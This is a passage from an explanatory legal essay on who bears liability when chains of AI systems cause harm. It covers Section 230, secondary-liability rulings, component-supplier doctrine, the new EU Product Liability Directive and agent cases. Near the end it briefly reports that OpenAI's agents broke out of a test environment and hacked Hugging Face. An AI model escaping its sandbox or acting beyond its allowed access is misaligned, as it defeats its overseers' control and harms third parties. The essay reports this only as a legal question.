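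The court also asked what duty each claim would enforce. A claim fails if it would oblige Meta to monitor other people's content. The users could still sue for breach of contract, because that duty came from Meta's own promises. The drawback is that Meta writes the contract. In a later case, a judge read its terms as placing duties on users and containing only aspirations for Meta.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman, had a stronger argument. Facebook ads falsely showed him endorsing cryptocurrency schemes, and he alleged that Meta had known about them since 2019, according to Midpage's case summary, *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). He also alleged that Meta's tools had helped make the ads. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* describes how the tools "mix and match" an advertiser's pictures, video, text and audio, and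 use generative AI to favor the versions people are more likely to interact with. The judge refused to dismiss the case because whether the tools' help was a material contribution depended on facts still in dispute.

Two rulings from 24 March 2026 come closest to the investment ad. The law professor Goldman (2026) compares them in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. Both involved "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which scammers talk up cheap shares they own, then sell them at the inflated price. Federal judge Richard Seeborg decided both cases and reached opposite results.

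The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had lost money on a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images from an advertiser's message. If the advertiser promised astronomical weekly returns, the tool would produce a series of ads around that promise. Judge Seeborg accepted that Meta would not have come up with the language without the scammers, but held that it was "still the creation of Meta". He allowed claims for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment to go ahead (Tushnet, 2026).

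The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were people whom the ads falsely showed endorsing the investments. They complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Judge Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses, and Meta had only given the scammers neutral tools for spreading the ads. Thomas Kehl, whom scammers impersonated in much the same way, won his case in Frankfurt six months later.

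Under these two rulings, a platform can lose its protection by writing part of an ad but not by choosing who sees it. Yet in the hypothetical campaign where investors lost $100,000, the targeting did more damage than the text. The deceptive text alone caused $10,000 of the loss, and adding the platform's targeting caused another $60,000. Section 230 would probably protect the platform from liability for the targeting if someone else wrote the text.

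This gives a platform a legal reason to leave the writing to another company's model, and it makes the investment ad a borderline case. The platform did not write any of the three hundred versions, but it tested them and gave most of the budget to six. Section 230 covers that if choosing among finished ads is distribution. If it is more like the mixing and matching in Forrest's case, a court could find that the platform helped develop the ad people saw. Meta's contribution in that case involved changing the ads themselves, so a court seems more likely to treat the platform's choice as distribution.

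Judge Seeborg nonetheless dismissed the *Bouck* case on 11 June under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars large class actions under state law over false statements connected with nationally traded securities. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that the false statements were partly Meta's, but that argument made it a securities fraud case. If the statements did not affect their decision to buy, their claims failed for that reason instead. Another California judge applied the same reasoning to two similar cases in July. Goldman doubts that a claim under federal securities law would do any better.

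The 1998 act would not necessarily stop the investors in the example, because it generally does not apply to someone who sues alone or to a private scheme whose shares are not traded on a national exchange. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for a law firm, argue that Judge Seeborg went further than he needed to in March. They say he could have denied Meta protection because it had contributed materially to the ads, without treating it as their creator. They consider the difference "monumental", because contributing to someone else's false ad suggests aiding and abetting, while creating one suggests that Meta itself made the false statement.

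### The service's own design

A victim can also argue that the harm came from how the service works, regardless of what its users post. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the model for such claims. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video, and many users believed the app would reward them for going over 100. The parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because Snap could have removed the filter without reviewing or changing anything its users posted.

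On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury applied similar reasoning to much larger parts of a service. The plaintiff, K.G.M. in court papers, said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and suffered depression and anxiety as a result. Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, and compared the apps to a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

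The jury found Meta and Google negligent. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, reports that it awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has to pay 70% ($4.2 million) and Google 30% ($1.8 million), according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. The two companies ran separate services that competed for the same person's time, so the jury could compare their conduct more directly than it could compare the conduct of a model provider and an ad exchange.

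Both companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to overturn the verdict. Meta argued that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge refused on 9 June. She found ample evidence for the verdict and for punitive damages, and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protected the companies, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Google said it planned to appeal.

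Meta's argument has some force. Nobody would scroll endlessly through blank pages, so infinite scroll does harm only in combination with content people want to see, whereas the speed filter could encourage dangerous driving even if the user never posted anything. But the fact that two causes work together does not make either of them harmless. If the same videos would have held K.G.M.'s attention for one hour a day without autoplay and notifications, and held it for six hours with them, those features made a large difference, and Meta could have changed them without judging any of the videos. Courts disagree about whether that is enough to take the claim outside Section 230.

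The highest courts of Massachusetts and Nevada allowed similar claims by their states in April 2026. The federal judge in Oakland, California, who is handling thousands of related lawsuits, let most of the claims proceed but found that many of the disputed features were part of publishing, so Section 230 placed "a fairly significant limitation" on them.

Presenting a claim as a design claim does not always avoid Section 230. Rohingya plaintiffs from Myanmar argued that Meta had designed Facebook to encourage the hateful posts that incited violence against them and their villages. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, decided on 28 April 2026, all three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that Section 230 barred the case, and two wrote separate opinions. Meta opposed the plaintiffs' request for a rehearing by the full court, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.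 The plaintiffs' injuries depended on what the posts said, whereas K.G.M.'s lawyers could argue that almost any sufficiently absorbing content would have had the same effect on her.

The investors' claim looks more like the Rohingya plaintiffs', because an ad for a risky fund is harmful only if it is misleading or reaches the wrong people. Arguing that the auction should not promote unchecked claims would mean asking the platform to monitor ads, which *Calise* does not allow. The investors might do better to ask for a limit on how much of a budget the system can move to a single version of an ad, or on how narrowly it can select an audience. A platform could adopt either limit without reading any ads, just as Snap could have removed its filter. No court seems to have accepted this argument for advertising, and the *Suddeth* ruling suggests that a California judge would reject it.

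### Who has to go to trial

The outcome often depends on how early a case ends, since a company may spend millions of dollars on a trial even if it wins. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made it harder to end a case early. Meta had cited Section 230 in asking the Oakland judge to dismiss many of the claims against it. She mostly refused, and Meta appealed immediately. A company normally has to wait for the final judgment before it can appeal, but courts make an exception for a few rulings that a later appeal could not effectively correct. For example, a government official who is immune from being sued at all would lose that benefit by having to stand trial first.

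The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is only a defense to liability and does not give companies a right to avoid trial. A company that invokes the statute argues that its conduct was lawful, and a court can correct a mistake about that afterward. The court pointed to other statutes in which Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit. Only one other federal appeals court had squarely decided the question, and it reached the same answer in 2016.

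Meta relied on the statute's provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The court thought that Congress might have added it to cover lawsuits seeking a court order instead of damages, or just to be thorough. Mike Masnick objected in *Section 230 stories* (Masnick and Beadon), a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, citing the legal historian Jeff Kosseff, who argues that Congress added the provision specifically to prevent litigation.

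The ruling did not decide whether Section 230 covers design features or the failure to warn about them. It let some 2,400 federal lawsuits continue, and the court also refused to delay the first trial, in a case several states had brought against Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). On 26 August, in the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The terms include an independent auditor with broad access to information (OPB, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*).

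Meta has also asked the Supreme Court to settle the law. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August against the Nevada ruling, it argues that deciding how to present other people's content is as much a part of publishing as deciding whether to present it. Meta considers endless scroll and notifications to be the same kind of choice as a newspaper's selection of front-page stories. By Meta's count, appeals courts and state courts are split eight to four, with the Nevada court in the minority. Meta filed a second petition over the Massachusetts ruling, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026). Both petitions were still pending when Meta announced the settlement. If Nevada and Massachusetts are among the 47 states, the settlement may have ended the disputes behind the petitions, and the Court would then need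 another case to settle the law.

### Assisting someone else's wrong

If Section 230 does not apply, the victim still has to show that the platform did something wrong. The scammer committed the fraud, so any liability for the platform would most likely be secondary, meaning liability for helping or encouraging someone else's wrongdoing. Two Supreme Court decisions have made secondary liability difficult to prove.

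*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money, failed to remove enough of its accounts, and recommended its posts to people who might be interested.

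The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It reasoned that helping someone commit a wrong means consciously taking part in it and trying to make it succeed. The more a defendant helped, the less a plaintiff has to prove about what it knew, and vice versa, but these plaintiffs had little evidence that the companies had helped with the attack or known about it. The companies had treated the group like their billions of other users, and their algorithms matched any content with any user likely to want it. The Court described the relationship as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". It left open liability for a platform that deliberately promoted a terrorist group's content, or whose help was so extensive that it amounted to taking part in every attack.

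On the same day, the Court declined to decide in *Gonzalez v. Google* whether Section 230 protects recommendations. The claims were much like those in *Taamneh* and seemed likely to fail with or without the statute.

*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, involved copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were repeatedly downloading or sharing pirated music. A jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019, and an appeals court later threw out that amount but upheld part of the finding of liability. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court reversed because a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service that way. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that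 the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

Cox had done neither. It had policies against piracy, sent warnings and cut off some customers. Internet access also has many lawful uses. The Court held that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough for liability. Sony objected that this would leave little purpose for a 1998 statute that protects internet providers from copyright claims if they meet certain conditions. The Court replied that the statute creates defenses and does not make anyone liable.

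Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She would have kept the older principle that someone who aids and abets an infringement can be liable for it. She concluded that Cox lacked the intent required even under that principle, because it knew which internet connection had been used to infringe but not which of the connection's possibly many users was responsible.

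*Cox* is binding only for copyright, and *Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute. An investor who accuses a platform of assisting a fraud would usually rely on state law. California law requires that the platform actually knew of the specific wrong and gave substantial assistance. State courts do not have to follow the Supreme Court on state law, but *Taamneh* drew on general common-law principles, so judges may well find it persuasive.

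### The indifferent optimizer

These tests tend to favor automated systems. A system that maximizes sign-ups applies the same rule to a fraudulent fund as to an honest one, so it can help the fraud without anyone intending to. Its operator can cite this equal treatment as evidence that it did not intend to help any particular advertiser. But in the investment example, that rule sent the misleading ads to vulnerable people. An employee who picked out those ads and mailed them to worried retirees would look like an accomplice, even though software that does much the same for thousands of advertisers looks neutral.

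Even so, courts should not infer intent whenever an algorithm causes harm. The law on assisting wrongs developed to identify accomplices, and it would be unfair to treat every company that sells a useful service as one. Someone who lends a stranger a phone is not responsible for the call. But if no one meant the harm, negligence is a better test than intent for deciding who should have prevented it, because it depends on whether the company took reasonable care. A negligence claim can succeed only if Section 230 does not bar it and the court accepts that the company owed the victim a duty.

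Judge Seeborg was less willing to accept indifference in the March *Bouck* ruling. He thought even a quick look at one of the ads would have raised suspicion. Meta replied that software, not a person, had reviewed it. He found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim to know nothing. Goldman criticizes him for passing too quickly over the hard question of when a company knows what its software has processed. Software scans billions of items, and if every scan counted as knowledge, a platform that screened more ads would face more liability.

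A narrower rule might avoid this. It could treat a company as knowing what its software has concluded, but not everything the software has processed. Meta's fraud scores, as Reuters reported them, would then be important evidence. If Meta's system estimated a 90% chance that an advertiser was committing fraud, and Meta charged that advertiser more as a result, it was not treating the advertiser like everyone else. Equal treatment was a main reason for the result in *Taamneh*. Meta could answer that 90% is not certainty and that the higher price was meant to discourage scams. A jury might accept either account. The scores would probably not matter under the *Cox* test, since knowledge combined with inaction is not enough. A rule based on the scores could also lead companies to stop calculating them, unless the law separately required them to look for fraud.

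### The investment ad under the three tests

In the fraudulent version of the example, the advertiser is plainly liable but has disappeared. The table shows how the other companies would probably fare.

| Company | Protected as a publisher of others' content? | Open to a claim about its design? | Liable for assisting the fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Probably not, since its model wrote the text | Yes | Unlikely if the requests looked ordinary |
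| Platform | Yes for choosing the audience, probably not for text from its own AI tools | Possibly, if the change would not require it to review ads | Only with strong evidence that it knew |
| Ad exchange | Probably | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

The model provider has the weakest protection from Section 230, although it is furthest from the investors. Goldman says *Bouck* can be read to mean that the statute hardly applies to new material a generative model produces. But the provider has little way of knowing about the fraud, and Arnold & Porter argues that *Cox* should protect general-purpose AI tools from secondary copyright claims because they have substantial lawful uses. The investors would need to show that the provider was negligent or that the model was a defective product.

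The platform's position depends on facts the investors cannot see at first, such as whether its tools changed the wording and what its fraud score was. If the court dismisses the case before the parties exchange evidence, the investors may never learn these facts.

The exchange is the best protected because it auctions space for ads that others wrote, applies the same terms to everyone, and knows little about any of the ads. Its financial interest in the sale does not affect its protection under Section 230. Unlike the European court's test, Section 230 does not depend on whose interest the ranking serves.

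In the lawful version, the claim against the platform is even weaker. If the advertiser honestly believed its ads were accurate, there was no fraud to assist. The advertiser may have been careless in not reading all three hundred versions, but secondary liability does not normally extend to helping someone be careless. So when harm comes from a combination of systems, the company whose system made the largest difference is the least likely to be held liable under American law.

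### The case for immunity and the price of harm

The main argument for a broad Section 230 is that it protects lawful speech by ending lawsuits early. In *Roommates.com*, the court warned that without immunity in close cases, websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Suppose a small discussion forum earns one cent from a typical post, and one post in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend. The average legal cost is then 50 cents a post, fifty times what the forum earns, even if it wins every case. It would be cheaper to delete any post that might lead to a lawsuit. The people whose posts are deleted have no claim against the forum, so it faces no legal risk from them for deleting too much.

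Masnick and Beadon argue that the August ruling removed this protection, because companies may now have to go through a trial before an appeals court can correct a judge's mistake. That seems partly right. Judges can still dismiss cases at the start, as Judge Seeborg did in *Suddeth*, and a trial judge can permit an early appeal. But the Oakland judge refused that permission earlier in the litigation. The size of Meta's settlement suggests how much pressure a pending trial can put even on a company that could afford to fight for years, and a small forum could not afford to fight at all.

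However, immunity also removes a financial reason for the platform to prevent harm it can control. In the earlier example of three companies that could each check a campaign, the best outcome was for both the provider and the platform to check. If Section 230 protects the platform and the exchange, leaving the provider to pay for all the harm, only the provider checks. If the provider escapes liability too, no company checks. That example is invented, but the audits of ad delivery showed that a platform's choices can make a real difference to who sees an ad.

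The argument for immunity is much weaker for ads than for ordinary posts. Advertisers pay the platform, so it loses money when it rejects honest ads and has some reason to avoid doing so. It can also check who an advertiser is before showing an ad, and include the cost of the check in the price. A platform that earns $20,000 from a campaign can afford a check that would be too expensive for a post worth one cent. As under the European control test, a platform worried about lawsuits might still turn away honest advertisers.

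Congress could remove the protection for paid ads only. It would then have to decide how to treat posts that users pay to promote and videos whose makers share in the ad revenue. The investors would still have to prove negligence or knowing assistance, and that the ad caused their loss. But a court could examine how the platform chose the ad's audience, a question it does not reach under *Suddeth*.

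## Model providers and makers of components

A model provider probably cannot rely on Section 230 for text that its own model generated. But its customers often build the model into their own products, and product law has long had rules for companies that supply parts for other companies' products. These rules mostly protect the supplier if the part was sound.

Product law mainly covers injury and damage to property, so this section uses an example of physical injury instead of the investment ad. Suppose a startup builds a diet app on a general AI model. A user with kidney disease asks the app how to eat less salt. It recommends a salt substitute made of potassium chloride, and she is hospitalized because her kidneys cannot clear the extra potassium.

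### Sound parts and defective parts

Under the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* of product liability law, which many courts follow on this point, a component supplier is liable in two situations. In the first, the component was defective and the defect caused the injury. In the second, the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and this caused the injury.

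If the user mentioned her kidney disease, the app passed this on, and the model still recommended potassium, the model may be defective. But the startup may never have asked about illnesses, or may have left the answers out of its requests to the model. In that case the model received no information about her disease, and its advice was reasonable for a healthy person. The defect is then in the app's design, and the model provider is liable only if it helped substantially with that design.

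The rule exists because the supplier of a general-purpose part would otherwise have to study every customer's product, including products in fields it knows nothing about. Suppliers of raw materials get similar protection. In the 1980s, a Texas company called Vitek used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants, which broke down inside many patients. Vitek went bankrupt and the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996, because Teflon had many safe uses and Vitek had designed the implants. The rule can hurt victims, because the company that the law holds responsible may be unable to pay, as Vitek was.

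*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article by the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila in the Journal of Tort Law, uses these rules to think about AI. It divides an AI system's life into programming, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and implementation, and points out that different companies may handle each stage or supply parts for it, such as labeled data. It proposes that courts consider:

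- how much expertise each company had compared with the others;
- at what stage safety measures would have been most efficient;
- the context in which someone deployed the system;
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks;
- how far each company took part in the outcome that caused the harm.

How these factors apply depends on the kind of model. A general model that anyone can download is the closest to a raw material. Its provider may not know that the diet app exists and cannot change the startup's copy. Unlike a supplier of sand, however, the provider makes many design choices, including what the model refuses to answer. It is also hard to say when a general model is defective, because every model makes some mistakes and there is no specification for its advice about kidneys comparable to a bolt's rated strength. A court would probably ask whether a reasonable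 design change, such as training the model to ask about illnesses before it recommends supplements, would have prevented the injury.

Responsibility for a defect in a fine-tuned model depends largely on who did the tuning. If the startup did it alone and removed the model's habit of asking about illnesses, the startup is responsible for the resulting defect. If the provider's engineers chose the training examples, tested the app and advised on what it should ask users, they helped design the product. Many cases will fall in between, because providers sell automated tuning services in which the customer supplies the data and the provider's computers do the training. Under the *Restatement*, technical help with a component does not by itself count as substantial participation. A provider that reviews each tuning job for dangerous uses participates more actively than one that reviews none, which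 could unfortunately discourage providers from doing these reviews.

The hosted model is the hardest to fit into the doctrine. It runs on the provider's computers, so the provider may be able to monitor requests and can change the model for every customer overnight. A bolt maker cannot do either once it has sold the bolts. The test under the doctrine is whether the supplier took part in designing the finished product, and a provider that offers thousands of customers the same service has not helped design any one customer's product. But this protection makes less sense for a supplier that never gives up control of its part. If doctors had complained about the potassium advice for months and the provider had changed nothing, it would struggle to defend a negligence claim, whatever its position under the doctrine.

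### Suits against chatbot makers

A federal court in Florida applied the component rule to AI in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), he had allegedly fallen in love with one of them and may have understood its replies as encouragement to die. Garcia also sued Google, where the app's technology began. After the technology moved to a separate company, Google licensed it, rehired key engineers and provided cloud computing.

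Google argued that the complaint did not show that any Google part was in the app or that Google had substantially participated in integrating one. The judge disagreed, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's note *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, because the complaint alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and had provided technical infrastructure the app could not work without. If those allegations were true, Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models" and could be liable as a component maker. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

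The ruling seems better read narrowly, since Google allegedly helped develop the technology, which goes far beyond renting out computers. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that a company could be liable for supplying the digital infrastructure behind an app, but that broader reading would make every cloud company potentially liable when its customers build something dangerous. The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what Google had contributed.

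Settlements have left many of these questions open. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) noted in June 2026 that few of the American cases against social media and chatbot companies had reached a final decision. The number of cases is still growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. It also reports five new private complaints. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit that month over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman with epilepsy to reduce the medication that was keeping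 her alive.

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so these cases are unlikely to settle much about suppliers' liability. A court can find the chatbot defective without deciding whether the fault was in the model or in the product built around it. The startup with the diet app and its model provider would have to argue over that question.

### The new European directive

Under European law, the victim has less need to win that argument. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that companies first place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Member states must pass matching national laws by that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

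The new directive expressly makes software a product, and the European Law Institute notes that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Liability is strict, but free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A hobbyist who publishes a small model this way would not be liable under the directive, but a company that sold an app built on that model could be.

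In the diet app example, the startup is liable for the whole app, including any defective model it built in. The provider is liable too if its model was defective and made the app defective. The user can then collect all her damages from either company, because the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. A court may reduce the award if she was at fault, perhaps for ignoring her doctor's instructions, but not because a third party also contributed to the harm. National law governs how the companies divide the damages between themselves.

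The provider has a defense much like the American component rule. It avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the startup's instructions. Under the American rule, by contrast, the victim generally has to show that the part was defective or that its supplier helped design the product.

The directive also helps with evidence. If the user presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant records, and to present them in a form that she can understand. The order has to be proportionate and must take account of trade secrets. The court then applies several presumptions, all of which the companies can try to rebut:

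| What the user shows, or the company does | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company does not disclose the evidence it has to | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
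| Proof is excessively difficult, even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption could matter most for chains of AI systems, because it applies especially to technically complex cases. The user must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, so it isn't enough to show that nobody understands the model.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the product may learn after release, and how other products that people can be expected to use with it may foreseeably affect it. The directive may therefore cover some emergent harm. If a provider could foresee that many apps would leave out a user's medical history, a model that never asks for it might be defective, even if it performs well in tests that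 include the history.

Keeping control of a model after release also exposes its provider to more liability. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It cannot do so if the defect was caused by its own software update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software was within its control. This defense is therefore much less useful to the provider of a hosted model than to one whose customers have downloaded the model. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as its manufacturer. Heavy fine-tuning could count as such a modification. The company that did the tuning could still defend itself by proving that the defect was in a part it had not affected, but this may be very hard to prove for a neural network.

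A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defense. The defense might protect a provider from liability for a new kind of failure, but it should not help much with invented facts, which are a well-known problem in the industry.

### Products, services and information

The victim must first show that a product caused the harm. The directive does not treat information as a product, and it covers services only if they are digital and a product needs them to work. In the *Krone* case of 2021, the EU's highest court refused to apply the old directive to harmful health advice in a newspaper. AI companies might argue that a model's output is also only information, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*. But MLex notes that *Krone* was a simpler case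 and did not concern a component.

The European Law Institute distinguishes harm caused by the software's own operation from harm caused by content the software only displays. Suppose someone posts a home remedy for a skin complaint and mistypes the treatment time as eight hours instead of eight minutes. A platform that only displays the post is in the same position as a newspaper that prints it. If the platform's AI writes its own version of the remedy and gets the time wrong, the software's own operation has caused the injury. The Institute reaches the same conclusion if most posts give the correct time but the ranking system has learned to select the one with the longest time.

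That last case closely resembles the investment example, in which the platform picked the six most misleading ads out of three hundred. But the platform itself runs the auction software that ranks the ads. The Institute would distinguish a product from a service by asking who chooses the software, decides when to run it, feeds it data and checks the results. By these criteria, the advertiser uses the language model as a product, and the platform uses its auction software to provide a service to advertisers.

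The platform might still be liable as the maker of software for its own use. In the earlier case *Veedfald*, the EU's highest court applied product liability to a defective fluid that one hospital had made to treat a patient at another hospital run by the same authority. The Institute is unsure whether the court would extend this to software so closely tied to a service, and only that court can settle the question.

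### Harm that the directive leaves out

The directive covers only death and injury, damage to property that people do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses. The European Law Institute gives the example of defective investment software, which could lose someone their savings without giving them a claim under the directive. It adds that the directive will often not cover harm from discrimination, manipulation or the exploitation of vulnerable people. These are among the most likely harms from advertising.

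| Harm from an ad | Can the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An investor loses savings in a fund | No |
| A woman never sees a job ad because of how the platform delivers it | Not by itself |
| A victim of a scam feels anxious and ashamed | Only if it becomes a medically recognized illness |
| A reader falls ill after following invented health advice | Yes, if a defective product caused it |

If a scam made an investor ill, the directive could cover treatment and lost wages, but not the lost savings, because the illness did not cause that loss. In American law, the economic loss rule similarly keeps purely financial losses generally out of product liability. To recover their savings in either the EU or the United States, the investors would need a claim based on negligence, fraud, contract or consumer law.

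The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, together with the new product rules, to make some of those other claims easier. It dealt with fault-based claims under national law and would not have made anyone strictly liable. It would have given victims better access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. Some national laws allow people to recover financial losses through fault-based claims, so the proposal might have helped an investor who could not use the Product Liability Directive.

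The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules.

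Neither argument quite addresses the gap. The new product rules already cover the harm an exploding charger does to people and property, and the AI Act sets duties for companies but does not compensate their victims. A stronger case for new legislation is that 27 different national systems still govern claims for financial loss and discrimination. Van Sparrentak also wanted the rules to cover testing and development, and the product rules would not cover a model that had never been on the market or in service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, discussed this concern in a separate interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). He said recent incidents showed that neither businesses nor the public were fully protected when AI companies ran experiments that caused harm.

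National law can sometimes fill the gap. A false statement in a search summary can harm a person or company without causing any injury that the Product Liability Directive covers. In 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). It was unusually hard for Google to blame anyone else, because it supplied the model, used it to write the summary and ran the search page. If a smaller search engine had bought the same model from Google, each company could have blamed the other.

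### When an agent acts

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies from defending themselves by blaming the AI. In the diet app case, neither the startup nor the provider could escape liability in California by arguing that the model had decided on potassium by itself.

The law does not make either company liable, however. The user still has to prove her claim. A provider can no longer blame its model, but each company can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the injury, or present evidence that the other was more at fault.

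Srinivasan points out that AB 316 provides no way to divide liability when agents from several companies work together. The component rule does not help much either, because it assumes that somebody chose the parts. If the diet app's agent picks another company's nutrition agent by itself, the startup has in effect assembled a product from parts it never selected. Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose among joint and several liability, shares based on fault, and a presumption that the company behind the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption would give the victim an obvious company to sue and encourage that company to limit which other agents its own may call on. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that another agent had failed.

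A federal appeals court took up a related question on 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store, then sued under the main federal anti-hacking law, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. In March, a lower court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant away from Amazon.

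The Ninth Circuit lifted the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the result depended on how the assistant worked:

1. The user tells the assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's computers.
3. Perplexity's computers return instructions about where to go next.
4. The user's own browser sends the requests to Amazon.

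Perplexity's computers never connected directly to Amazon's. The court held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person" under the statute, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. It was also reluctant to extend the law in a way that might make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

The Ninth Circuit's decision concerned one word in one statute. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's warning that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its users. Goldman, commenting on the same case, raises the concern that clearing Perplexity may expose those users to claims instead.

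The ruling also gives companies a reason to route an agent's actions through the user's device, because the result might have been different if the agent had contacted Amazon from Perplexity's computers. This distinction makes some sense in a law about hacking, but it would be a poor rule for deciding who pays for harm, because the route of a request has little to do with who could have prevented the harm.

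The idea that the user acts through the agent also gives no clear answer when nobody intended what the agent did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mike Masnick reports in Techdirt a general view that the hacking law probably does not apply, partly because no human decided to break in. OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test, so there was no separate user to blame. A negligence claim over how OpenAI ran the test would fit such a case better.

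### Fixing the model or fixing the product

The argument for making the provider liable is that one change to a model protects everyone who uses it. Suppose 1,000 apps use the same model, and each could stop the bad potassium advice with its own $10,000 filter. If the provider can fix the model for $2 million, that is much cheaper than spending $10 million on filters. The provider also sees complaints from many customers, while a startup may see only one and take it for an accident.

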